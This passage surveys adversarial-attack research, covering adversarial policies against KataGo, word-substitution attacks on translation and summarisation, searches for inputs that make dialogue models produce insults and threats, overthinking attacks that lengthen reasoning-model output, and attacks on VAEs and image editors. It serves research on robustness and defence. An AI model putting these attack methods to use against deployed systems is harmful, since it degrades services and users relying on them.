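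The method also made the recogniser transcribe classical music as speech, at −20 decibels, and speech as silence. All of these attacks required full knowledge of the recogniser, and Carlini and Wagner fed it the sound files directly rather than playing them through a loudspeaker.

### One wrong action or a lost game

A program that plays a game or steers a robot chooses an action at every step, and each action affects what the program faces next. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that most earlier attacks on such programs, including those by Huang and colleagues (2017), altered what the program observes. An attacker who can do this can treat each step as a classification problem, with the action as the label.

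But a wrong action does not always do harm. In a table-tennis video game, moving the bat the wrong way costs nothing while the ball is travelling towards the opponent. If $r_t$ is the program's reward at step $t$, an attacker who wants the program to do badly over a whole episode must minimise the expected total,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

This attacker can ignore most steps and concentrate on the few where a mistake loses the point. An early action that looks harmless may also be worth changing if it leads to a bad position later.

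Some attacks aim only to cause a single error. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), an adversary plays a board game against a model that generates moves. The adversary picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. An illegal reply shows a gap in what the model has learned about the rules, regardless of who is winning.

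Gleave and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker that cannot alter the victim's observations and instead acts as another player in the same environment. A strategy trained to attack the victim this way is called an adversarial policy. Wang and colleagues follow the same approach. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, lowering the victim's total reward is the same as winning. The attacker may make any legal move, so the rules of the game replace the limit on the perturbation.

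A defence against altered observations may be useless against an attacker that acts through other agents in the victim's environment. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained third parties in a shared environment to make the victim fail, and found that one such defence had no effect on the attack.

### Adversarial policies against Go programs

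Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its neural network on any position but could not compute gradients through it. Their adversary learned from the results of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and when planning ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker's goal, winning, was therefore also the training objective, so the attack needed no surrogate for KataGo's mistakes.

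Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that took much less computation to train than KataGo and beat it by exploiting a specific weakness. Winning alone was not enough, because a stronger Go player would also beat KataGo. Their adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and lost to human amateurs.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes two attacks on the Go program KataGo. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. After the researchers blocked this trick, a new adversary learned to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then capture the ring. This "cyclic" attack also worked when KataGo searched ahead. Human experts could learn it and beat several superhuman programs without computer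 help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether defences could stop the attack. They first had to define robustness for Go, where nobody plays perfectly and some opponent can always win in principle. They asked whether KataGo makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs to train a winning adversary, and whether more search by KataGo fixes the problem. Computation takes the place of the $\epsilon$ used for images, since a system is more robust if beating it takes more computation.

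KataGo's developers had been adding cyclic positions to its training since December 2022, and the new networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against those networks. They also built their own defended version over nine rounds, alternating between training the attacker and the defender. The table combines results from Tseng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and two of the project's web pages, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

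| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defence | Last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
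| Nine-round defence | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round defence | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences make KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searches a lot. But every defended network still lost often to at least one adversary that took much less compute to train than the network itself. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that a human would hardly notice. In one new kind of attack, an adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

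Changing the network's design has not solved the problem either. The programs previously known to be vulnerable all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a transformer, the design behind large language models, and cyclic attacks beat it too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that learns mainly from games against itself may rarely meet such positions. *ResTNet* (2024), which combines the two designs, reports that the cyclic adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. That result comes from only 24 games, and KataGo's history suggests that a program that resists an existing adversary may still lose once the adversary is retrained against it.

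KataGo has since moved towards transformers. The notes for its May 2026 release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training them, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* says that this analysis service now uses KataGo's strongest transformer network. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against an adversary trained to beat them, so the 56% win rate against the May 2024 network is still the best guide to how vulnerable KataGo is.

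## Attacks on translation, captioning and summarisation

A sentence has many good translations, and a photograph or news story has many good captions or summaries, so an output that differs from the expected one isn't necessarily wrong. A speech recording, by contrast, has more or less one correct transcript.

Models for all three tasks write one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it can use. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a logit and a probability, as a classifier does for its labels. The model picks a token, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

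$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_t P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, while under sampling it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Each choice affects later ones, so a different word early on can change the rest of the sentence.

A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about $6\times10^{44}$ strings of ten words. With so many possible outputs, neither of the usual goals for attacks on classifiers works well. If any change counts as success, the attacker succeeds when "the boy ran home" becomes "the boy ran to his house", even though the meaning is the same. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) left this goal out because its method could easily achieve it every time, and the changed word might be only "the" or "a". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measures harm and change separately.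 One measure is the expected damage from the worst permitted attack, and the other is how little the output probabilities move when the input changes slightly.

Cheng and colleagues point out that an attack demanding one exact sentence may fail only because the model cannot produce that sentence from any input.

### Replacing every word, or inserting a few

*Seq2Sick* uses two goals that lie between these extremes. The first is an output that has no word in common with the original at any position. Let $s_t$ be the original word at position $t$ and $z_t^{(w)}$ the logit of word $w$ there. The attacker minimises

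$$L_{\text{non-overlap}}=\sum_t \max\Big(z_t^{(s_t)}-\max_{w\neq s_t} z_t^{(w)},\ -\kappa\Big).$$

This applies the Carlini–Wagner logit margin, with the same cut-off $\kappa$, to every position at once.

The second goal is for chosen keywords $k_1,\dots,k_n$ to appear anywhere in the output:

$$L_{\text{keywords}}=\sum_{i}\min_t\ m_t\Big(\max\Big(\max_{w\neq k_i} z_t^{(w)}-z_t^{(k_i)},\ -\kappa\Big)\Big)$$

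Because of the minimum over $t$, the attack tries to insert each keyword at the position where this is easiest. Two keywords may have the same easiest position, so the function $m_t$ returns infinity for any position that a keyword already occupies, and the attack tries other positions for the remaining keywords. Suppose one keyword scores 1 below the top word at position 2 and 3 below it at position 3, while another scores 2 below and 2.5 below. The attack first tries to insert both at position 2. Once the first keyword occupies that position, the attack tries to insert the second at position 3.

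The attacker's changed input must also consist of real words. The model represents each word as a vector of numbers, and most vectors don't correspond to any word. Cheng and colleagues first changed the vectors freely and replaced them with the nearest words at the end, but a keyword attack using this method failed on all 100 sentences they tried. They therefore replaced the vectors with those of real words after every step. They also penalised the sum of the lengths of the changes to the word vectors, which favours changing only a few words.

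The table gives their results for summaries of news sentences from the Gigaword collection and for English–German translation. The inputs averaged 30.1 words for summarisation and 11.5 for translation.

| Goal | Summaries: success | Input words changed | Translations: success | Input words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared word at any position | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
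| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

These rates overstate how often the models made a mistake. To get the German words for "dog sits" into a translation, the attack replaced "swim trunks jump" in the English sentence with "dog Leon comes", so a correct translation would mention a dog. In a summarisation example, the source text reported that Slobodan Milosevic had ordered troops back to barracks and might avoid a NATO attack. After the adversarial attack replaced the word "ordered" with a name, the summary changed from one about the troops' return to "nato may not attack kosovo". The two summaries share no words, but the second is also reasonable.

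Cheng and colleagues checked whether altered sentences had kept their meaning by running a sentiment classifier on 500 of them, and the sentiment changed in only 2.2%. This is weak evidence, because a sentence's meaning can change while its sentiment stays the same, for example when swimming trunks are swapped for a dog.

### Choosing the whole caption

An attacker can demand much more from a captioning model, because an image allows tiny changes to many pixels. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning*, tried to make three models write captions that the researchers had chosen. They also tried partial captions, which fix the words at some positions and leave the others free. If $y_O$ is the set of fixed words, one of their two methods solves

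$$\max_\delta\ \log P(y_O\mid x+\delta)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2,\qquad P(y_O\mid x+\delta)=\sum_{y_H}P(y_O,y_H\mid x+\delta),$$

where the sum runs over every way of filling the free positions $y_H$. An attack succeeds only if every fixed word appears in its place. Each figure below comes from 5,000 attempts with this method, using five target captions for each of 1,000 photographs.

| Captioning model | Whole caption fixed | All but three words fixed | One word fixed |
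|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | 99.3% | 56.0% | 89.1% |
| SCST | 99.2% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| Show-and-Tell | 44.0% | 34.1% | 46.1% |

For the first two models, the attack succeeded less often when it had fewer words to match. Xu and colleagues made the partial captions by removing words from whole ones, so any output that matches the whole caption also matches the partial one, and the partial goal can't be harder. The lower rates must come from the search, which has to approximate the huge sum. The other method reached about 75% with three free words, still well below the result for whole captions.

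Show-and-Tell was harder to control because it receives information about the image only before the first word, while the other two models receive it at every step. Attacks on it succeeded less often for words later in the caption.

The high success rates depend on the choice of targets. Xu and colleagues used captions that the same model had written for other photographs, so they knew it could produce them. In a small test with other kinds of sentence, only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced passive captions such as "A bike is ridden by a man with a dog", and no model fully reproduced the captions with relative clauses.

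Xu and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, which lowered the probability of the original caption. One resulting caption began "A girl green" and then repeated "green" to the end. Unlike a classifier, which still returns a valid label when its original label changes, a captioning model can go from a sensible caption to nonsense. Xu and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to count such changes as successes.

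More recent work often measures how much an attack worsens a caption. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge to compare captions with a reference in the same language. Images altered to disrupt captions in one language also worsened captions in the others, which suggests that the attacks affect more than the wording of one language.

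### Comparing the damage to input and output

For translation, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed counting an attack only if the output loses more meaning than the input. Let $x'$ be the altered sentence, $y$ a human reference translation of the original sentence, and $y_M$ and $y'_M$ the model's translations before and after the attack. A score $s_{\text{src}}(x,x')$ measures how similar the two inputs are, from 0 to 1. A second score, $s_{\text{tgt}}$, compares each translation with the reference, and the relative loss is

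$$d_{\text{tgt}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)-s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y'_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)}\right).$$

The attack succeeds if

$$S=s_{\text{src}}+d_{\text{tgt}}>1,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d_{\text{tgt}}>1-s_{\text{src}}.$$

Suppose the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.36, a relative loss of 0.4. If the source similarity is 0.9, then $S$ is 1.3 and the attack succeeds, because the output lost 0.4 while the input lost only 0.1. If the source similarity is 0.5, then $S$ is 0.9 and the attack fails. The translation's score is the same, but the input lost 0.5, so much of the change in the translation may be legitimate.

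The test needs a good measure of similarity. Michel and colleagues asked people to rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of reference and machine translations in English, on a scale from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning in well-formed language). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these ratings and each of three automatic similarity scores, where 1 is perfect.

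| Automatic score | What it compares | French inputs | English translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Sequences of whole words | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| METEOR | Words, including synonyms and related forms | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| chrF | Short sequences of letters | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Michel and colleagues chose chrF, although its lead over METEOR on the English side was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation in the human ratings unexplained. They also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF score above 0.78. Sentences with the same meaning therefore usually score highly, but this doesn't establish that most high-scoring sentences have the same meaning.

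They used the test to compare three attacks that each replaced three words. All three tried to maximise

$$\sum_t\log\big(1-P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x')\big),$$

which rises as the model becomes more likely to get the next word wrong, assuming that it has written the reference correctly so far. The attacks differed only in which replacements they allowed. The table gives the averages for one French–English model.

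| Permitted replacement | Source similarity | Relative loss | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the ten words with the nearest vectors | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translation most, but it changed the input just as much. Swapping letters was the only method whose average stayed above 1 for every model and language pair. That ranking partly reflects the choice of chrF, since swapping two letters leaves most short letter sequences intact. For Czech and German, source similarity measured with METEOR was higher for the nearby-word attack than for letter swaps.

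A training experiment supports the ranking without relying on a similarity score for the inputs. Michel and colleagues trained models only on altered sentences paired with the original translations. The quality of ordinary translations fell by 2.3 to 3.2 points out of 100 with unrestricted replacements, but by less than half a point with swapped letters. Unrestricted replacements probably did more harm because many of them changed the correct translation, so the models learned from wrong answers.

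### When nobody knows the new correct output

The test rejects attacks that change the input a lot, but some of those may still expose real mistakes. The difficulty is that the old reference translation no longer applies. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, describe one way to do without it. The evaluator translates the altered sentence into the other language and back, then compares the result with the altered sentence itself. If $f$ is the model under attack, $g$ a second model that translates in the opposite direction and $\mathrm{sim}$ a similarity score, the relative loss is

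$$d_{\text{src}}=\frac{\mathrm{sim}\big(x,g(f(x))\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(x',g(f(x'))\big)}{\mathrm{sim}\big(x,g(f(x))\big)}.$$

A large loss may come from either model. Lai and colleagues give an example in which replacing "huge" with "light" in a Chinese sentence led to a good English translation but a poor translation back into Chinese. To filter out such cases, they start a second round trip from the English translation. If the English sentence returns nearly intact, the return model $g$ is probably working, and they attribute the first loss to the attacked model. Since the second trip also uses the attacked model, the filter can discard real failures when that model makes another mistake there.

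Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, use a coarser goal. Their attacker tries to alter a negative film review so that it stays negative but its translation becomes positive. The attack succeeds if a classifier gives the new translation a different label from the original translation, by a large enough logit margin, and the two translations differ enough.

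In one successful attack, the French translation of "unflinchingly bleak and upsetting" meant roughly "light and moving, endless", a clear error that would mislead a reader. In another case, the translation was correct but the classifier wrongly labelled it positive, so the attack had fooled the classifier instead of the translator. To make such cases less common, Sadrizadeh and colleagues require the translation to change substantially, but a correct translation can also change substantially if the input does.

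Parsing has the same problem in a more severe form. A dependency parser works out the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. Changing "I am a writer" to "I fire a writer" changes the correct links, so keeping the old parse as the reference would penalise a parser for being right. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, used two other parsers to estimate the new correct answer. If $A$ is the parse from the attacked parser, $B$ and $C$ are those from the other two, and $a$ measures agreement, their attacker tries to increase

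$$a(B,C)-a(A,B)-a(A,C).$$

The score is high when the two reference parsers agree and the target disagrees with them. (The paper calls its function a difference, but the signs make sense only if it measures agreement.) Other terms raise the score for fluent sentences that stay close to the original meaning.

Han and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on a tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They asked trained volunteers to check 50 altered sentences for each task. The table shows the share of sentences with at least one error. The automatic figures cover only sentences on which the two reference models agree.

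| Task | Unaltered, automatic | Attacked, automatic | Attacked, checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 40.7% | 89.0% | 72% |
| Tagging | 45.7% | 89.0% | 52% |

The automatic test greatly overstated the success of the tagging attack. A likely reason is that the attacker gets the same reward when the two reference models are both wrong and the target is right. The attack's effect is also smaller than its success rate, because the target models already disagreed with the references on over 40% of unaltered sentences.

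### Replies that are always unacceptable

An evaluator doesn't need to find a correct output if they can list outputs that would be unacceptable for any input. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, did this for models that reply to a line of conversation. They wrote about 1,000 insults, threats and other hostile replies, then searched for an input that would make the model produce each one. The input didn't have to resemble any earlier message.

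For a target reply $y$ with $m$ tokens, they minimised

$$-\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)+\lambda R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is low when a separate language model finds the input plausible. Setting $\lambda$ to zero allows any string of words. Researchers later used much the same fixed-target objective on chat models.

He and Glass argued that a whole reply is a better target than a keyword, because a word like "kill" is ordinary in technical support, where it means stopping a program. They also noted that a threatening sentence in a translation is not necessarily a failure, because the original may have been a threat.

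There were several criteria for counting a reply as found. The strictest requires the model to produce the reply under greedy decoding. A weaker test, meant for sampling, requires the average log-probability of the reply's words to reach the average for real replies in the test data. A tougher version requires every word to reach that threshold. The results below are for the models with an attention mechanism, which lets a model focus on different input words at each step. The last two columns give results for plausible inputs only.

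| Training conversations | Greedy, any input | Average word, plausible input | Every word, plausible input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support | 0% | 49.2% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Film subtitles | 6.6% | 60.8% | 9.8% |

The last row is not surprising, because film subtitles contain many hostile lines. The Ubuntu result is more interesting, because those conversations are mostly friendly. More than 70% of the hostile Ubuntu replies that met the strictest sampling test did not appear in the training data.

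However, a reply can meet the threshold and still be unlikely to reach a user. For the Ubuntu model, the threshold corresponds to a probability of about 2% per word, so a four-word reply followed by the end token could pass with a total probability of about three in a billion. The comparison with real replies is still meaningful, because any particular sentence is improbable when a model can say the same thing in many ways. It shows that the model scores some hostile replies about as highly as appropriate ones, and many slightly different hostile replies could add up to a larger risk.

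The zeros under greedy decoding could have come from a weak search. To check, He and Glass ran the search on 500 ordinary replies that the Ubuntu model was known to produce, and it found inputs for 82.8% of them. The search was therefore fairly good, though it could still have missed inputs for some hostile replies. For 500 random strings of common words, it found no input that met any of the tests on any model. This supports the view that some exact targets can't be reached, at least by this method.

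### Outputs that are merely long and expensive

An attacker may not care what the output says, as long as it costs a lot to produce. A model that writes token by token does more work for every extra token, so delaying the end token wastes time and energy. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, measure such attacks by an amplification factor,

$$\mathrm{AF}(x')=\frac{M(x')}{\operatorname{median}_{x_0}M(x_0)},$$

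where $M$ is the number of tokens, the time taken or the energy used, and $x_0$ ranges over comparable ordinary inputs. Counting tokens requires no reference answer and no judgement about meaning.

Gu and colleagues report that an early attack on three translation systems changed a single character or token and increased processing time by 85% to 3,153%. A related attack on image captioning increased processing time by up to 484%.

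Such figures depend heavily on the limit on output length. In the study that introduced the first attack, 1,370 of the 1,455 public translation models examined had a limit of between 500 and 600 tokens, far longer than a normal translation. If a normal output has 25 tokens and an attack always runs to a limit of 500, the amplification factor is 20. Raising the limit to 1,000 increases the factor to 40 without making the attack any better.

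Reasoning models write out long intermediate work before they answer, which gives the attacker much more room to lengthen the output. The attack in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) aims to make this work as long as possible while keeping the answer useful, to avoid suspicion. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "overthinking", in which the model stays on the task and eventually stops, from "unbounded drift", in which it strays from the task or can no longer stop. Checking the answer's quality might catch drift but miss overthinking.

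Reported increases in output length vary widely. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models and lengthened outputs by up to 26.1 times on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Inputs developed on a small model also worked on large commercial ones. Among the attacks that Gu and colleagues survey, one produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary requests, another produced up to 46 times as many, and a third lengthened responses from OpenAI's o3 model by more than 2.5 times. The headline ratio of 286.7 for one of these attacks compares the output's length with that of the attacker's short prompt, not with that of a normal output.

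The extra work is easy to measure, but whether it is excessive can depend on the input. A hard problem warrants more work than an easy one, so Gu and colleagues exclude naturally hard inputs from their definition of amplification. *Inducing Overthink* alters the logical structure of a problem, exploiting the tendency of reasoning models to write at length when information is missing or contradictory. Some extra work is reasonable on such a problem, because the model has to detect the flaw, but a comparison with the original problem counts that work as part of the attack's effect. The altered problems also produced longer outputs than problems from which people had deliberately removed a premise.

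## Attacks on models that generate images

Unlike an attacker who only wants a long output, an attacker who wants a model to produce a particular kind of picture has to account for the output's content. This is difficult because there is no known formula for whether a picture shows, for example, a kitten. Researchers first encountered this problem with models that compress images, and later with text-guided image editors, which people can use to alter photographs and imitate artists.

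### Sending one picture and receiving another

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks trained together to compress images and restore them. For an image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of a latent vector $z$, a much shorter list of numbers than the image. The model draws each entry from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an image, called the reconstruction. Training pushes the reconstruction to resemble the input. It also keeps the distributions close to a standard normal distribution, so that similar latent vectors decode to similar images.

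Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagine two people who share a VAE and save bandwidth by sending each other only latent vectors. An attacker has a copy of the VAE but cannot change the transmitted data. The attacker puts a slightly altered picture of a kitten on a web page, and the sender shares it with the receiver. The receiver's decoder then produces a different picture, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

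Write $G(x)$ for the reconstruction of $x$, $x^*$ for the altered image and $y_t$ for the kind of picture the attacker wants the receiver to see. Kos and colleagues define the attack as

$$\min_{x^*}\ \|x-x^*\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad O(G(x^*))=y_t,$$

where the oracle $O$ reliably recognises pictures of class $y_t$. The class can be anything the model is able to draw. A forger might want the same digit in different handwriting.

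For image classifiers, researchers use an oracle to check that the altered input still shows what it showed before. In attacks on generative models, the oracle checks the output instead, so researchers rely only on the small distance between the original and altered inputs to keep the input's meaning the same. A small distance was not always enough. Kos and colleagues show 12 attacks on photographs of house numbers, all meant to make the model reconstruct a zero. Eleven of the reconstructions were zeros, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros, and two more could be read as either the original digit or a zero.

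### Three substitutes for the oracle

The oracle has no gradient, so Kos and colleagues tried three surrogate losses, each added to a penalty on the size of the change. They tested these losses mainly on VAE-GANs, which are VAEs trained with an extra network that makes the reconstructions look more realistic.

The first surrogate objective used by Kos and colleagues makes the problem an attack on a classifier. The attacker trains a classifier to predict the digit from the latent vector, then alters the image until the classifier outputs the target label. This appeared to work almost perfectly on MNIST, where every altered image received the target label for eight of the ten target digits. The reconstructions were much worse. When the target was a 4, none counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues found that the classifier sometimes assigns a confident label to latent vectors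 unlike any in the training data, which the decoder cannot turn into a plausible digit. An altered image can therefore satisfy the objective without producing a reconstruction of the target digit.

The other two surrogates use a target image $x_t$, such as a picture of a zero. One compares the reconstructions and the other compares the latent vectors:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=d\big(G(x^*),\,G(x_t)\big),\qquad L_{\text{latent}}=\|E(x^*)-E(x_t)\|_2.$$

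Here $E$ is the encoder and $d$ is the reconstruction error from the VAE's training loss. The formula omits a second term, which also comes from the training loss. The latent loss is faster because computing it doesn't require the decoder. The table compares the three on MNIST, SVHN (the house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces).

| | Latent classifier | Reconstruction loss | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
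| Mean $L_2$ change, MNIST | 3.36 | 3.68 | 2.96 |
| Mean $L_2$ change, SVHN | 1.77 | 2.36 | 2.80 |
| $L_2$ change, CelebA | not tested | 8.98 | 9.78 |
| Seconds per 1,000 SVHN images | 274 | 895 | 242 |
| Convincing zeros out of 100, SVHN | no effective setting found | about 5 | about 85 |

On SVHN the latent attack also made changes about a fifth larger, which is unlikely to explain a gap between 5 and 85. Kos and colleagues conclude that the latent attack "consistently gives the best results", but in their own test on faces the reconstruction loss gave better results with smaller changes. They judged that test by eye because faces have no natural classes.

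To count successes on digits automatically, they encoded each reconstruction again and gave the new latent vector to the classifier. This works better than classifying the altered image directly, but the classifier still makes mistakes. In one test of the latent attack, the target was a particular image of an 8, and no attack counted as a success. After the attack, the classifier still labeled every 0 as a 0 and gave every other digit a wrong label that wasn't 8. The most likely explanation is that it mistook the reconstructed 8 for a 0, in which case the attacks may have worked.

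Another result looks like an error. For attacks aimed at single images, the reconstruction loss and the latent distance have the same reported success rates, to two decimal places, for all 90 pairs of digits. Kos and colleagues say they expected this because the target images were the same. But two different losses are unlikely to produce identical rates for every pair, so one table may be a copy of the other.

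### Why the untargeted version failed

Kos and colleagues also tried to push the latent vector as far as possible from its original position, without choosing where it should go. The attacker then minimises

$$\lambda\|x-x^*\|-\|E(x)-E(x^*)\|.$$

If the encoder moves the latent vector by $k$ for every unit of change in the image, a change of length $r$ gives the attacker an objective of $(\lambda-k)r$ to minimize. When $k$ is larger than $\lambda$, the objective keeps falling as $r$ grows, so the attacker does best to make the change as large as possible, which destroys the picture, while a smaller $k$ makes it best to change nothing. A targeted attack avoids this because the distance to a target cannot fall below zero.

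*Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) describes an attack that sets a fixed limit on the perturbation, as attacks on classifiers do, and maximises the distance between the latent codes of the original and perturbed images. The attacker does not choose what the reconstruction looks like. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) considers a more powerful attacker who changes the latent vector itself. It counts anything that ruins the reconstructions as a success, including making a batch of outputs all look alike.

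### Disagreement about attacking the output

At about the same time, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, reported that attacking the output directly had failed. When they minimised the distance between the reconstruction and a target image, the reconstruction only became blurred. They had more success with the latent code. Because a VAE's encoder produces a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

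$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z\mid x_t)\big)+C\|\delta\|.$$

Even this attack was much harder than fooling a classifier. Changes of the size that fool classifiers barely altered the reconstructions, and each step towards the target image required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. Like Carlini and Wagner, Tabacof and colleagues found that a classifier's logits also change in proportion to the distortion. But a reconstruction has no equivalent of the point where a classifier's label switches, so they gave up on a yes-or-no test of success and plotted the whole trade-off between distortion and closeness to the target.

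Kos and colleagues replied that the failed attack sounded like their reconstruction loss, which they had found "very successful". But on SVHN, which both groups used, their own attack succeeded only about 5 times in 100, which supports Tabacof and colleagues. The two groups' MNIST results do conflict, but their experiments differed. Tabacof and colleagues attacked plain VAEs, drew latent vectors at random and tried to reproduce one particular picture. Kos and colleagues mostly attacked VAE-GANs, used the mean latent vector and accepted any reconstruction of the right digit.

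Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) compared both attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, running each with 51 different penalties on distortion. They plotted the distance remaining to the target against the distortion of the input, both scaled from 0 to 1, and measured the area under the curve. The table gives this area as a percentage, so 100 would mean that the attack got no closer to the target. DRAW is an autoencoder that builds up its picture in steps; these tests used 16.

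| Model | Attack on latent code | Attack on output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW without attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW with attention | 95 | 47 |

So attacking the output was possible after all, and against DRAW it worked far better than attacking the latent code. The comparison slightly favours the output attack, because that attack minimises the same pixel distance used for scoring. Two later papers, *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) and *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021), call the latent attack the most effective one known, but the figures compared here support that claim only for the simpler models.

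Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also found that no attack reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input. Kos and colleagues changed each colour value in their face images by about 22 steps out of 255 on average, nearly three times the usual limit for classifiers. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much distortion a successful attack may use.

### Perturbations that protect a picture

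Stable Diffusion and similar editors contain an autoencoder, so the same attacks apply to them. These editors are latent diffusion models. In training, the encoder compresses an image, the program adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the latent vector, and a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise by minimising

$$L_{\text{denoise}}=\mathbb E_{t,\varepsilon}\,\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|_2^2,$$

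where $z_t$ is the latent vector after $t$ steps of added noise. To edit a photograph, the model starts from a noisy version of its latent vector, removes the noise step by step under the guidance of a text prompt, and decodes the result. To imitate an artist, a forger first trains the model a little further on some of the artist's pictures, which is called fine-tuning.

Researchers have mostly used adversarial examples against image-generating models for defence. The owner of a picture adds a small perturbation before publishing it, hoping that the model will fail when somebody tries to edit or imitate the picture. The owner has to choose how the model should fail, and researchers have proposed several options.

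Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, offer two in a tool called PhotoGuard. Their encoder attack moves the picture's encoding to that of a chosen image, such as a plain grey one. Their diffusion attack makes the editor's final output match a chosen image:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|E(x+\delta)-z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2,\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2.$$

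The function $f$ is the whole editing process. The goals of the encoder and diffusion attacks correspond to the latent and reconstruction losses for VAEs, but the difference between them matters more here because the model also reads a prompt. In one example, the prompt asks for a photograph of two men watching tennis to be edited into a wedding scene. The edited image still shows the men in wedding suits after the encoder attack, though with obvious flaws, while the diffusion attack removes the suits entirely. Computing gradients through many rounds of denoising for the diffusion attack required more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor had, so Salman and colleagues used only a few rounds.

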